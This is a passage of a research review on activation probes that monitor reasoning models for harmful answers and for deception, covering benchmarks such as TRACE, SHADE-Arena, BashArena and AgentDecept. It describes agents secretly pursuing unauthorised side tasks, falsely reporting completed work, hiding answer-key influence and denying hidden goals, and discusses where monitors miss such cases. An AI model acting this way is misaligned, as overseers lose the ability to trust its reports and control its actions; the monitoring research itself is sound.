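Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, labelled requests, traces and answers separately. In one of their examples, a user asks how to hide mace from airport security. In its trace, the model describes ways to conceal it, then refuses in its answer, so the request and trace are harmful but the answer is safe. Their benchmark has 5,000 triples of request, trace and answer, generated by two safety-trained models and by versions of the same models edited to suppress refusal. They labelled 57% of the requests, 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers unsafe. The trace and answer labels disagree in individual cases even though these percentages are almost equal.

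They also tested 18 guardrail models, which are separate classifiers that read text and flag unsafe content. Fourteen did best on prompts, next best on answers and worst on traces. WildGuard, which Chrabąszcz and colleagues used to label their data, had an F1 of 86.4 on prompts, 69.9 on answers and 59.6 on traces. (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, here on a scale of 0 to 100.)

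### How a request detector can pass for an answer detector

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 16% of harmful requests and never to a harmless one. A probe gives every harmful request a score of 1 and every harmless request a score of 0, and carries no information about what the model will do. Its AUROC for predicting harmful answers depends on the mix of requests in the test set:

| Share of requests that are harmful | AUROC for predicting a harmful answer |
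|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.96 |

Adding harmless requests to the test set makes the probe look better because it ranks all of them correctly. Leaving out the prompt's tokens wouldn't solve this, since attention carries information about the request into the trace's activations. The simplest remedy is to test only on harmful requests.

The refusal probe in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to tell whether a probe predicts a refusal or only detects a harmful request. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so a probe that detected only harmful requests would have been right on every training example. In models that often comply with harmful requests, the score rose during the trace, stayed high, and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before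 the answer. They interpret this as an intention to refuse that the model suppresses at the end. A probe that detected only the harmful request would also give high scores in the middle of the trace. The drop is harder to explain that way, because the request hadn't changed. Averaging the score over the whole trace would misclassify many of these cases as refusals.

Probes for harmful requests can transfer well between related models. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained such probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to the reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled from them. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words such as "kill", AUROC changed by no more than 0.011, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. As the earlier rotation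 example suggests, such a rotation need not reduce a probe's performance much.

How often the probes flagged prompts changed more than how they ranked them. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of benign but harmful-sounding prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones. Tsatsos used only raw prompts, with no chat template or reasoning trace, so the experiment tests the effect of different weights, not reasoning.

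*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that a request detector also worked on Qwen3-8B with thinking on, before the model had written any reasoning. This is expected because Qwen3's activations on the prompt are the same whether thinking is on or off.

### Labels for single sentences

A probe needs labels for parts of a trace to find harmful content within it. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives one of 16 labels to each of 56,931 sentences from 1,018 harmful or partly harmful traces. The labels include breaking a harmful task into steps and inventing a benign motive for the user. Linear probes on each sentence's mean activation reached an F1 above 85 at separating harmful sentences from safe ones, but only 46 to 50 on the full set of labels.

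Some of these labels depend on later text. A sentence noting that an activity is illegal counts as "risk acknowledgement" if the model then refuses, and as "performative safety" if it then helps. A probe applied to that sentence can get the label right only if the model's eventual behaviour is already predictable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned most of the labels, after people had labelled 691 sentences. Kakkar and colleagues checked that the overall label frequencies matched, but this doesn't show that individual sentences have the right label.

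The data also suggest that a text monitor would often get little warning. In 70% of the traces that reached harmful instructions, none of the five preceding sentences expressed a safety concern or made an excuse for complying.

Chacón Menke, Phan and Kamioka (2025), in *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*, labelled another 52,473 sentences with 20 behaviours and compared them with the harmfulness of the final answer. Sentences detailing a harmful method were associated with answers that scored 1.28 standard deviations higher on harmfulness, and sentences suggesting a safe alternative with answers that scored 1.45 lower. Stating a legal concern was associated with a difference of only 0.32, so a probe that detects talk of legality would be a weak predictor of whether the answer is safe.

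Expressions of uncertainty were associated with more harmful answers (0.88 standard deviations), but this may partly reflect differences between models. DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B expressed uncertainty in 7% of its sentences and gave harmful details in 20%, compared with 1% and 6% for Qwen3-8B. Pooling the two models' data would produce a correlation even if uncertainty and harmfulness were unrelated within each model.

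Chacón Menke and colleagues also built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour. Vectors built from all four models' sentences detected behaviours better than those built from the target model's sentences alone, which suggests that a probe for this purpose doesn't need on-policy text.

### A probe trained on the reasoning itself

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested probes only on harmful requests, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising that a request was harmful. They used five open reasoning models, three from the s1.1 series and two distilled from R1. After each sentence of a trace, they cut the reasoning off, made the model answer, and used the benchmark's classifier to judge whether that answer was safe. The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's activation at the end of the sentence, reduced to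 50 principal components.

On StrongReject, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, the probe for s1.1-7B reached an F1 of 69.1, against 52.1 for GPT-4.1-nano reading the trace and 27.0 for random guessing. These scores treat safe answers, which were rarer, as the positive class. On a subset of 60 examples, the probe also beat the larger GPT-4.1 and seven computer science graduate students. Students who had studied 100 labelled examples did slightly worse than those who had seen none. Some said they had looked for cues such as the length of the trace or the word "illegal", which did not help.

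The probe's advantage was less consistent when measured by the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), which, unlike F1, doesn't depend on a threshold. For each measure, the table shows the text monitor that did best.

| StrongReject, traces of up to 500 tokens | Probe, F1 | Best text monitor, F1 | Probe, PR-AUC | Best text monitor, PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
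| s1.1-14B | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

On the two models distilled from R1, a text classifier ranked the cases at least as well as the probe did. Chan and colleagues conclude that activations predict safety better than text does, but on these two models the probe's higher F1 may come partly from a better-placed threshold.

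The probe could also predict the final answer before the trace ended. For s1.1-7B, F1 rose steadily from about 50 with none of the trace to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Activations at the end of the prompt therefore carry some information about which harmful requests the model will answer, but including the reasoning improves the prediction a lot. After 30 to 40 sentences, the probe predicted the answer the model would give 50 sentences later with an F1 of 50 to 60. Probes trained only to judge the answer the model would give immediately predicted these later answers better than probes trained specifically to do so. That would make sense if whether the model complies is often determined early in the trace. Chan and colleagues estimate that a monitor needs about half the trace for a reliable prediction.

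The study used reasoning traces for both training and testing, so it doesn't test transfer from chat. It does show that a linear probe can detect information about the upcoming answer beyond how harmful the request is.

### From ordinary messages to reasoning traces

Chrabąszcz and colleagues' study comes closest to testing transfer for harm probes. They used seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters: DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B, four Qwen3 models and two Gemma-4 models. Each probe used the model's activations on the prompt and reasoning trace to predict whether WildGuard would label the answer harmful.

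The researchers trained the probes on three kinds of text. The first was prompts and reasoning traces from the monitored model, labelled by how that model then answered. The second was messages from WildGuardMix, an existing safety dataset, formatted with the model's chat template and labelled with the dataset's own labels. The third placed the same messages in a fixed template that introduced them as a conversation with possibly harmful content, or placed only the response in a similar template. Only the first kind included reasoning traces generated by the monitored model.

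| AUROC on WildGuardMix's test set, averaged over seven models | Maximum pooling | Average pooling | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model's own prompts and traces | 0.960 | 0.954 | 0.855 |
| Trained on plain messages | 0.940 | 0.924 | 0.787 |
| Trained on templates with prompt and response | 0.921 | 0.931 | 0.705 |
| Trained on templates with the response only | 0.878 | 0.844 | 0.533 |

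With maximum pooling, probes trained on messages scored within 0.02 of those trained on real traces. The gap varied by model and was widest for the distilled Llama-8B (0.915 with messages, 0.971 with traces), while for Qwen3-32B the message-trained probe scored slightly higher. Last-token probes were the weakest throughout and also lost more (0.07) when trained on messages instead of traces, so pooling seems to make a probe less sensitive to the kind of text it was trained on.

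The probes in this comparison differ in their classifiers as well as their pooling methods. The maximum-pooled probes are neural networks that combine a dozen or more layers and have 46 to 86 million parameters, while the average and last-token probes fit a simpler Gaussian classifier at each layer. The size of the networks doesn't seem to matter much, since replacing each layer's network with a single linear projection lowered AUROC by only about 0.01 in the three Qwen3 models tested.

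Chrabąszcz and colleagues reported in an earlier workshop abstract that average pooling fell to near-random performance, but a rounding error caused this result. The Gaussian classifier compares two numbers in the thousands that differ by about 1, and the number format they first used could only represent values 8 to 16 apart at that size. With a more precise format, average pooling came within 0.011 of maximum pooling across all the training data.

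### What the prompt contributes

The probes in this test read the prompt as well as the trace, and the test set mixes harmful and harmless requests, so much of the score may come from recognising harmful requests. A detector that only labelled requests as harmful or harmless would need about 88% of the safe answers to come from harmless requests to reach an AUROC of 0.94. A detector that gave requests graded scores could reach it with a smaller share if the model complied more readily with some kinds of harmful request than others.

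Chrabąszcz and colleagues built a classifier on top of the probes and measured how its performance grows as it sees more of the trace. Its AUROC was 0.906 with the prompt and the first 5% of the trace, and 0.944 with the full trace. The median trace had only 592 tokens, so 5% is about 30 tokens. The classifier therefore reached almost all of its performance before the model had done much reasoning. It could be recognising the request, predicting how the model will respond, or both. Chan and colleagues' design can separate the two, but they didn't train on chat. Running the message-trained probes only on harmful requests would combine that design with training on chat.

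The short traces also limit the result. Maximum pooling produces false alarms on long texts, so a test on traces of a few hundred tokens is weak evidence about traces of ten thousand.

WildGuard's labels are also imperfect. Its F1 on answers in *TRACE* was 69.9, though it may be more accurate here because *TRACE* includes disguised attacks and models edited not to refuse. But if WildGuard sometimes labels a safe answer harmful because the request sounds alarming, a probe that reacts to alarming requests would be scored as correct when it makes the same mistake.

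The test keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the text from messages to reasoning, which is much of what a change of mode involves. But the messages come from an existing dataset, so this isn't the same as training a probe on the model's own answers with thinking off.

### A different dataset does more damage

When Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested their template-trained probes on prompts from Aegis, another safety dataset, the average AUROC fell from about 0.92 to 0.66. Gemma-4-12B's probe scored 0.307, well below chance.

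They recovered much of the loss without retraining the probes. They recorded the probe's output after every token of the prompt and trace, and summarised the curve in 55 numbers, such as its average, its slope and how far it ends below its peak. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict harmful answers from these numbers.

| AUROC on Aegis | Probe's final score | Trajectory classifier fitted on WildGuardMix | Trajectory classifier fitted on Aegis |
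|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.734 | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.875 | 0.863 | 0.932 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.789 | 0.803 | 0.867 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.726 | 0.810 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.720 | 0.786 | 0.900 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.307 | 0.802 | 0.933 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.462 | 0.835 | 0.907 |

For Gemma-4-12B, fitting the classifier on WildGuardMix raised AUROC to 0.802 without any Aegis data, and refitting it on Aegis raised AUROC to 0.933. Moving a threshold couldn't have produced these gains. The probe's output evidently still contained useful information that its final value summarized poorly.

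The repair needs labelled reasoning data even in the middle column, though a few thousand labelled traces gave most of the benefit. The template-trained probe's training data did not include the monitored model's behaviour after reasoning, while the trajectory classifier was trained on the model's own traces and answers. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better labels and not from the shape of the curve.

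The extra classifier doesn't always help. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared it with the probe's final score in 112 combinations of model, training set and test set. The classifier improved AUROC in all 34 cases where the probe's AUROC was below 0.70, by an average of 0.217. Where the probe's AUROC was already 0.80 or more, the average gain was zero, and performance got significantly worse in 14 of the 49 cases.

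On WildGuardMix, training on messages instead of traces lowered AUROC by about 0.02, while moving the template-trained probes to Aegis lowered it by about 0.26. The two figures come from different kinds of training data, but the difference is large. As with probes for lies, a new kind of case seems to reduce performance more than the presence of reasoning does.

### When the trace looks safe and the answer is harmful

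A harm probe would be most useful when reading the trace fails to reveal that the answer will be harmful. Chrabąszcz and colleagues collected 508 cases in which WildGuard judged the trace safe and the answer harmful. With thresholds set to flag 5% of safe answers in the same test set, the probe's final score caught 38.4% of these cases and the trajectory classifier caught 42.1%. The difference isn't statistically significant.

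Even with a threshold fitted to the test data, both methods missed more than half of the harmful answers that followed a safe-looking trace. Some of these cases come from Aegis, where the probes were weak overall, so the disagreement between trace and answer can't explain all the misses.

Some of the disagreements are also questionable. In one published example, the trace contains a plan for harmless prank calls and the answer suggests pretending to be a stranded hiker, which WildGuard labelled harmful. In another, a user asks for simulated messages that encourage self-harm, supposedly for research. The plan in the trace is to make the examples realistic while avoiding real harm, but the answer contains abusive messages telling someone to kill themselves. A careful reader of that trace might well have predicted the answer. Since WildGuard has a low F1 on traces, the 508 cases probably include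 many where it missed warning signs in the trace.

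## Deception probes on agents that reason and call tools

An agent may call dozens of tools before it reports back to the user, and it usually reasons before each call. A monitor meant to stop a bad action therefore has to score every step, not just the final answer. In October 2026, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI published a large test of deception probes in this setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the probes mostly on chat and applied them unchanged to these agents, so the study comes closer than earlier work on deception to testing transfer between modes.

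### Training data that is mostly chat

The researchers trained their probes to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes to be false. They divide these into contextual and introspective falsehoods. A contextual falsehood contradicts something earlier in the conversation, as when a tool call times out and the assistant reports a result anyway. Recognising an introspective falsehood requires knowledge of the model itself, as when the model denies having a hidden goal. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect because the label doesn't depend on which model reads the transcript. The training set, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), consists almost entirely of contextual falsehoods.

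FIBS contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which end in a falsehood. For about three-quarters of them, the researchers took an existing conversation and added a question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply. Both honest and deceptive conversations can end in a true or a false reply. In 39,250 transcripts, the reply is stock text that is true after one conversation and false after another, so a probe can't learn the label from the reply's wording and has to use the context.

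The rest includes negotiations, conversations in which users pressure the model to abandon a correct answer, and turns from a social deduction game that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's *Among Us* (2025) adapted for language-model agents. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning, and 5.2% involve tools. The median length is 568 tokens.

Almost all the text is off-policy, meaning that the models the researchers later probed did not write it. Only two of the nine models they tested as agents wrote any of the data, contributing 3% and 0.7%. Gemma-3-27B and a version of it edited not to refuse together wrote 47% of the final replies. Many of the false replies came from a model under a hidden instruction to lie, and the researchers then deleted that instruction from the transcript.

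### Four probe designs

All four designs read activations from six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. They differ in how many tokens they read and how they combine them.

LinearEnsemble, the most conventional probe, fits a separate logistic regression at each of six layers, using only the last token, and averages the results. MLPEnsemble does the same with a small neural network at each layer.

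EFC (early-fusion covariance) reads every token in the final user and assistant turns. At each token t it joins the six layers' activations and compresses them to 64 numbers, g_t. It then computes the covariance of these numbers over the n tokens,

C = (1/n) Σ_t (g_t − ḡ)(g_t − ḡ)ᵀ,

where ḡ is their mean. The score combines features of this matrix with a separate compressed average. The covariance preserves information that mean pooling loses. For example, two features may peak on the same token in one text and on different tokens in another, while their averages are identical.

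The axial probe is a small transformer that reads the same tokens as EFC. Each of its four blocks applies attention across tokens, then across layers.

| Probe | Tokens read | Parameters for Qwen3.5-397B | AUROC on held-out FIBS data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | Last | 25 thousand | 0.925 (average of single layers) |
| MLPEnsemble | Last | 6.3 million | 0.956 (average of single layers) |
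| EFC | Final two turns | 3.2 million | 0.997 |
| Axial | Final two turns | 7.3 million | 0.998 |

The last column measures performance on new examples of the kinds of falsehood the probes trained on. It says little about agents.

### Turning an agent's step into a chat turn

The probes don't read the agent's reasoning or its tool calls directly. After each tool call, the researchers append a question from the user, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then write the agent's reply themselves, once as "No." and once as "Yes.", each after an empty reasoning block. The probe scores both versions. If the agent has done something unauthorised, "No." is the lie, so the final score is

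contrast = s("No.") − s("Yes.").

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already used follow-up questions with a prefilled answer. Subtracting one answer's score from the other's cancels any shift that raises both scores equally, as an unusual task might, but not a shift that affects the two answers differently.

This read-out gives the probe a short question about earlier conduct and a short answer with no reasoning, which is very close to its training data. The agent's earlier work can affect the score only through attention. The probe reads about the same number of tokens after 5 steps as after 50, which avoids the problem with long inputs that *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* addressed with windows and maxima. The model must still find the relevant action in a long transcript.

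The chat template often removes the reasoning as well. The Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 templates keep an agent's earlier reasoning in context while it works, because they don't treat tool results as new user turns. The appended question counts as a user turn, so by default the templates then delete all the earlier reasoning. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, always keeps its reasoning.

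For Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3, the main results show that a model's activations can reveal a false denial about its earlier actions, even after the template has removed the reasoning. They don't show that a chat probe works on a reasoning trace, though detecting the denial may be just as useful for monitoring. But the activations at the question are not the ones the agent computed when it chose the action, and a live monitor would have to process the shortened transcript separately.

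### Ranking and recall on agents with a hidden side task

The researchers used two benchmarks. SHADE-Arena gives agents everyday office and personal tasks, and BashArena gives them system administration tasks. In some episodes, the system prompt also tells the agent to carry out an unauthorised side task without the user noticing. Claude Haiku 5.5 identified the first step that served the side task. That step and all later ones counted as positive, while earlier steps and all steps from honest episodes counted as negative.

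The probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor, a language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt. On BashArena, the abstract gives 0.980 compared with 0.976, both with Qwen3.5-397B as the agent. With Kimi K3 as the agent, EFC reached 0.991.

Those AUROCs are close together, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate differs much more. This table compares EFC with two text monitors on the same BashArena steps:

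| Agent | EFC: AUROC, recall | Claude Haiku 5.5: AUROC, recall | Agent's model as text monitor: AUROC, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.980, 73% | 0.976, 35% | 0.957, 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.972, 66% | 0.967, 51% | 0.866, no usable threshold |
| Kimi K3 | 0.991, 92% | 0.967, 48% | 0.978, 76% |

With Qwen3.5-397B, recall doubles while AUROC differs by only 0.004. The text monitors give whole-number scores from 0 to 100, and some gave 100 to more than 1% of innocent steps, so no threshold could keep their false positive rate to 1%. Part of the probes' advantage therefore comes from their finer scores.

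The best probe design varied between agents. On SHADE-Arena, at 1% false positives, EFC caught 65% of positive steps from Kimi K3 and LinearEnsemble caught 16%. For Nemotron-3 Ultra, EFC caught 29% and LinearEnsemble caught 46%. The probe with the highest AUROC on the training distribution would have been a poor choice for Ultra.

Larger agents were generally easier to monitor. For Qwen3.5, the best probe's recall on SHADE-Arena rose from 14% with 2 billion parameters to 46% with 9 billion, and was between 73% and 75% for the three larger models. For the three Nemotron-3 models, it rose with size from 23% to 39% to 46%. The smallest models were also poor agents (Qwen3.5-2B completed none of the main tasks), so they may often have failed to represent what they had done.

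Training on the full set instead of 39,000 transcripts also raised the average AUROC for every combination of four probes and three large models, and the confidence interval for the gain excluded zero in 9 of the 12 cases. Most gains were below 0.01, but MLPEnsemble gained 0.175 on Kimi K3. The amount of data seems to have mattered more than its variety in this range, since using all 28 kinds of data instead of 14 changed AUROC by at most 0.005 when the training set was held at 39,000 transcripts.

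### How much the agent results prove

With a 1% false-positive rate per step, a probe can raise false alarms in many honest episodes. Honest episodes from Qwen3.5-397B averaged about 31 steps on SHADE-Arena and 78 on BashArena. If false alarms were independent, 27% of the SHADE-Arena episodes and 54% of the BashArena episodes would contain at least one. False alarms probably cluster, which would lower both figures, but Hollinsworth and colleagues name false positives as a likely obstacle to deployment. An episode with a side task has many positive steps, so a probe is more likely to catch it at some point than its recall per step suggests, though an alarm several steps late may come after the damage.

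The researchers set these thresholds on the agents' own innocent steps. The recall figures therefore show how well a probe works after recalibration for agents, not whether a threshold from the training data would transfer.

The probes also have an advantage over the text monitors. The system prompt describing the side task stays in the agent's context while the probe reads its activations, so the probe could partly detect the instruction instead of the action. The early steps of side-task episodes guard against this because they share the instruction but count as negative. However, they make up only about a third of the negatives for Qwen3.5-397B on SHADE-Arena. A probe that detected only the instruction would score positive steps above all steps from honest episodes and the same as the early steps, for an AUROC of 0.83.

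The probes did much better than 0.83, and a detector of the instruction alone would catch no positive steps at a 1% false positive rate. But a detector that combined the instruction with the step number would also beat 0.83, because the positive steps come later in the episode. A stricter test would measure AUROC within side-task episodes, at matched step numbers.

The wording of the question may also improve results. On BashArena, the researchers asked "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", which matches the agents' instructions, since those describe the secret assignment as a side task. With a more general question, AUROC was lower by 0.03 to 0.06 for Qwen3.5-397B and by up to 0.12 for Kimi K3. An agent that developed a harmful aim on its own might not represent it as a side task.

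The labels seem good enough for these comparisons. Giving the judge the agent's reasoning as well as the action changed an estimated 2.7% of SHADE-Arena labels, compared with 1.4% from repeating the original request. On BashArena, both figures were below 0.2%.

### Keeping or deleting the reasoning

The most direct evidence on the effect of mode comes from Nemotron-3, Nvidia's family of open models, whose template can delete earlier reasoning or keep it. Hollinsworth and colleagues scored the same SHADE-Arena steps both ways, using the same model weights, actions, labels and probe, so the only difference was whether the agent's earlier reasoning remained in the context.

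| Agent | Total parameters | Change in AUROC when the reasoning stays |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 30 billion | Falls by 0.13–0.17 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 120 billion | Falls by 0.03–0.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 550 billion | Changes by less than 0.02 |

On Nano, AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.60 across the four probe designs, and the results for EFC and the axial probe were indistinguishable from chance. On Ultra, those two probes improved slightly. Reasoning in the context can therefore make a probe trained mostly on chat fail, though it doesn't always, even when the probe reads only a short question and answer.

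Two explanations fit the drop on the smaller models. The probe may have learned a direction that works only when the context looks like chat, since so few of its training transcripts contain reasoning. Or a small model may not retain information about its actions over thousands of tokens of reasoning, so the activations at the question no longer contain the answer. Retraining the probe on transcripts that keep the reasoning would help distinguish between these explanations.

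The trend with size is based on three models from one family. Results on Kimi K3 give it some support, because EFC and the axial probe both reached 0.98 on that model's SHADE-Arena steps with all the reasoning kept. LinearEnsemble, a simpler probe, reached only 0.89. Keeping the reasoning probably doesn't explain that gap, since the other two probes had no such advantage on Nemotron-3 when its reasoning was kept.

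The comparison also covers only part of what changes between chat and reasoning mode. The agents reasoned before acting in both conditions, so the actions never came from a model with thinking off. Evidence of the side task also remained in the system prompt after the reasoning was deleted. If an agent formed a plan only in its reasoning and then took actions that looked innocent, the model might be unable to recover the plan from the shortened transcript, and deleting the reasoning could hurt the probe instead of helping it.

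### When the reasoning contains a clue

A second test gave the opposite result. The researchers chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way all ten times, then told it which option the answer key marked. In deceptive cases, the key was wrong and the model argued for the marked option without mentioning the key in its visible answer. In honest cases, the key agreed with the model's original answer. In the follow-up question, the researchers asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. Answering "Yes." was a lie in the deceptive cases.

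Keeping the reasoning raised AUROC for every probe on all three Nemotron-3 models and Kimi K3, though the gain was negligible for EFC and the axial probe on Kimi K3. Some of the improvement may come from mentions of the answer key, which appeared in the reasoning in 98–100% of deceptive cases but only 60–74% of honest ones. A detector that checked only for these mentions would get an AUROC of roughly 0.62 to 0.70.

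The effect of keeping a reasoning trace depends on what it contains. On SHADE-Arena, the trace added a lot of text to a context that already included the instruction, and the smaller models' probes got worse. On the answer-key task, the trace made the reason for the answer more explicit. A single figure for how much reasoning degrades probe performance would hide this difference.

The researchers also used this task to test a threshold carried over from the training data. They set it to flag 5% of honest FIBS transcripts, using the score with "Yes." prefilled and not subtracting the score from the other version. On Nemotron-3 Super and Ultra, Kimi K3, and Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe caught 53–97% of lies and flagged at most 7% of honest answers. On the smallest model in each of the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 families, EFC and the axial probe flagged 20–97%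 of honest answers, so reusing the training threshold on a small model could make the monitor unusable.

The threshold also transferred well to the censored topics that Casademunt and colleagues studied. On Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe caught 86–100% of deceptive answers and flagged at most 4% of honest ones. On Kimi K3, with its reasoning kept, EFC and the axial probe caught every deceptive answer and flagged no honest ones, but LinearEnsemble caught only 17% of deceptive answers.

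These cases are easier to classify than they seem, because the researchers kept only answers that a judge had rated almost certainly deceptive or almost certainly truthful, which excluded 81–92% of each model's answers. The honest answers also came from between 2 and 22 questions, depending on the model, so a probe could do well partly by recognising the questions.

### Denials of a hidden goal

In the agent tests, the system prompt describes the side task. A model whose goal exists only in its weights is a harder case. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of the model organisms that Cooney and colleagues built from Qwen3.6-27B, and a new one that steers business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company.

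They asked each organism about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have. It denied having any of them, so its denial of the hidden goal was a lie and its other denials were honest. The template deleted the organism's reasoning, and they then asked a follow-up question, "Did you respond truthfully?" They used FIBS to train a separate axial probe on each organism's activations. As a baseline without a probe, they compared the probabilities the organism gave to "No" and "Yes" as answers to the follow-up.

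| Hidden behaviour | Axial probe, AUROC | Organism's own answer, AUROC | Axial probe's recall at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Avoids helping with harm to animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
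| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Gets mathematics wrong in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

Five of the eight AUROCs lie between 0.904 and 0.997, but at 2% false positives the probe caught well over half of the lies only for Bird Labs. The result above 0.99 comes from the organism that the researchers trained themselves. The probes' median AUROC (0.908) was no better than that of the organisms' own answers (0.913), so the probes' success seems to come more from asking a good question about the answer than from the probe itself. In the agent tests, by contrast, the best probe caught more positive steps at 1% false positives than the agents' own answers did.

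The Bird Labs organism has its hidden goal only when one line of the system prompt identifies the user as a business customer. When that line identified a free user, the organism gave the same kind of denial, and the probe flagged only 2% of these denials. That result is correct if the model has no such goal in that setting, but an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would find almost no sign of the goal.

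For the mathematics organism, AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the previous turn showed the organism getting a question wrong. The researchers take this as a sign that the model doesn't always believe it has the goal until the goal comes up in the context. But the example also makes the test easier, because only the deceptive cases now contain visible misbehaviour that contradicts the model's denial. The probe may be detecting that contradiction.

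### Why the results differ from the earlier failure

Cooney and colleagues reported a median AUROC of 0.75 for their best probe on these organisms. In an appendix, Hollinsworth and colleagues repeat the comparison using honest answers to control questions, which is closer to the original test, and reach a median of 0.94 with the axial probe.

To see how much the probe's design mattered, they also applied single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS. Those at the four deeper layers reached medians of 0.74 to 0.86. Switching from the best of them to the axial probe accounts for 0.09 of the total gain of 0.19. The rest, at most about 0.11, comes from differences they didn't separate, including the training data, the questions and the read-out.

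The reasoning trace may be one of the most important of these differences. In this comparison, the researchers kept the trace in the context, appended no follow-up question, and included only lies whose traces revealed the hidden goal. The average AUROC for the two gender organisms was 0.95, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 in the table above, where the template deleted the trace. The honest cases and the read-out also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the trace's effect. The results with the trace deleted are better evidence that a probe can detect something the text doesn't show.

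A larger dataset and a more complex probe fixed much of the failure, but not in every case. On the mathematics organism, the axial probe scored 0.70, compared with about 0.74 for the earlier probe.

### Replaying one model's work through another

Outsiders can't read the activations of closed models such as Gemini. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) therefore replayed other agents' transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations.

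Their benchmark has 477 tasks in simulated email, shopping, music and other everyday applications. Each task puts the agent under pressure, such as a conflicting order from an authority or a tool that fails. In one case, an agent exhausted its search quota and deleted no emails, then told the user that it had deleted all the relevant ones. A language-model judge compared each report with the record of what the agent had done and seen. The label depends on whether the report is misleading, regardless of the agent's intent.

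Across nine models, the deception rate ranged from 0% to 25% of the cases that the judge could decide. Most of the misleading reports made outright false claims, which Zhang and colleagues call falsification. The rest concealed a known problem or used evasive wording. For each type, the researchers trained a logistic regression on layer 27 activations, partly from synthetic dialogues, and scored each transcript by its highest token score. They applied these probes to the agent's own text, without the follow-up question used with the FAR.AI probes.

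| Tested on Gemini transcripts | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three types | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but at the strictest threshold, a 1% false positive rate, it caught only 7 of the 37 transcripts with false reports. It caught 21 at the next threshold and all 37 at the loosest. With so few positives, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate at the middle threshold is wide, from about 41% to 71%. The combined test added only two positives, far too few to judge the probes for concealment and evasion.

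The false-positive rates are for single innocent turns, while recall is for whole transcripts, which averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 2% rate per turn would flag 28% of innocent 16-turn transcripts. The AUROC suggests that the true share was much lower. At that threshold, the probe missed 43.2% of positive transcripts, and each of these scored below every innocent transcript it flagged. If the AUROC was computed on whole transcripts, as the counts suggest, at most 2.1% of all pairs of a positive and an innocent transcript can be misranked in this way, so the probe flagged at most about 5% of innocent transcripts and its false alarms must have been concentrated in those few.

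Replaying a transcript through an open model can show that the model's activations contain enough information to tell accurate reports from false ones. A probe on those activations could monitor a closed agent with little compute, as long as someone has the transcript. This works like a text monitor, except that the probe's output replaces a written verdict. It should suit contextual falsehoods, because the transcript usually contains the evidence that contradicts the report.

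Replaying a transcript through another model can't show what the acting model believed. The activations come from GLM-4.7-Flash, which took none of the actions, so they miss anything the agent computed but didn't write down. If one agent lies and another honestly makes the same statement after the same record of events, the replayed activations and scores are identical. Probes on the Bird Labs organism could use information stored in its weights, but replaying its denials through an unrelated model would remove that information.

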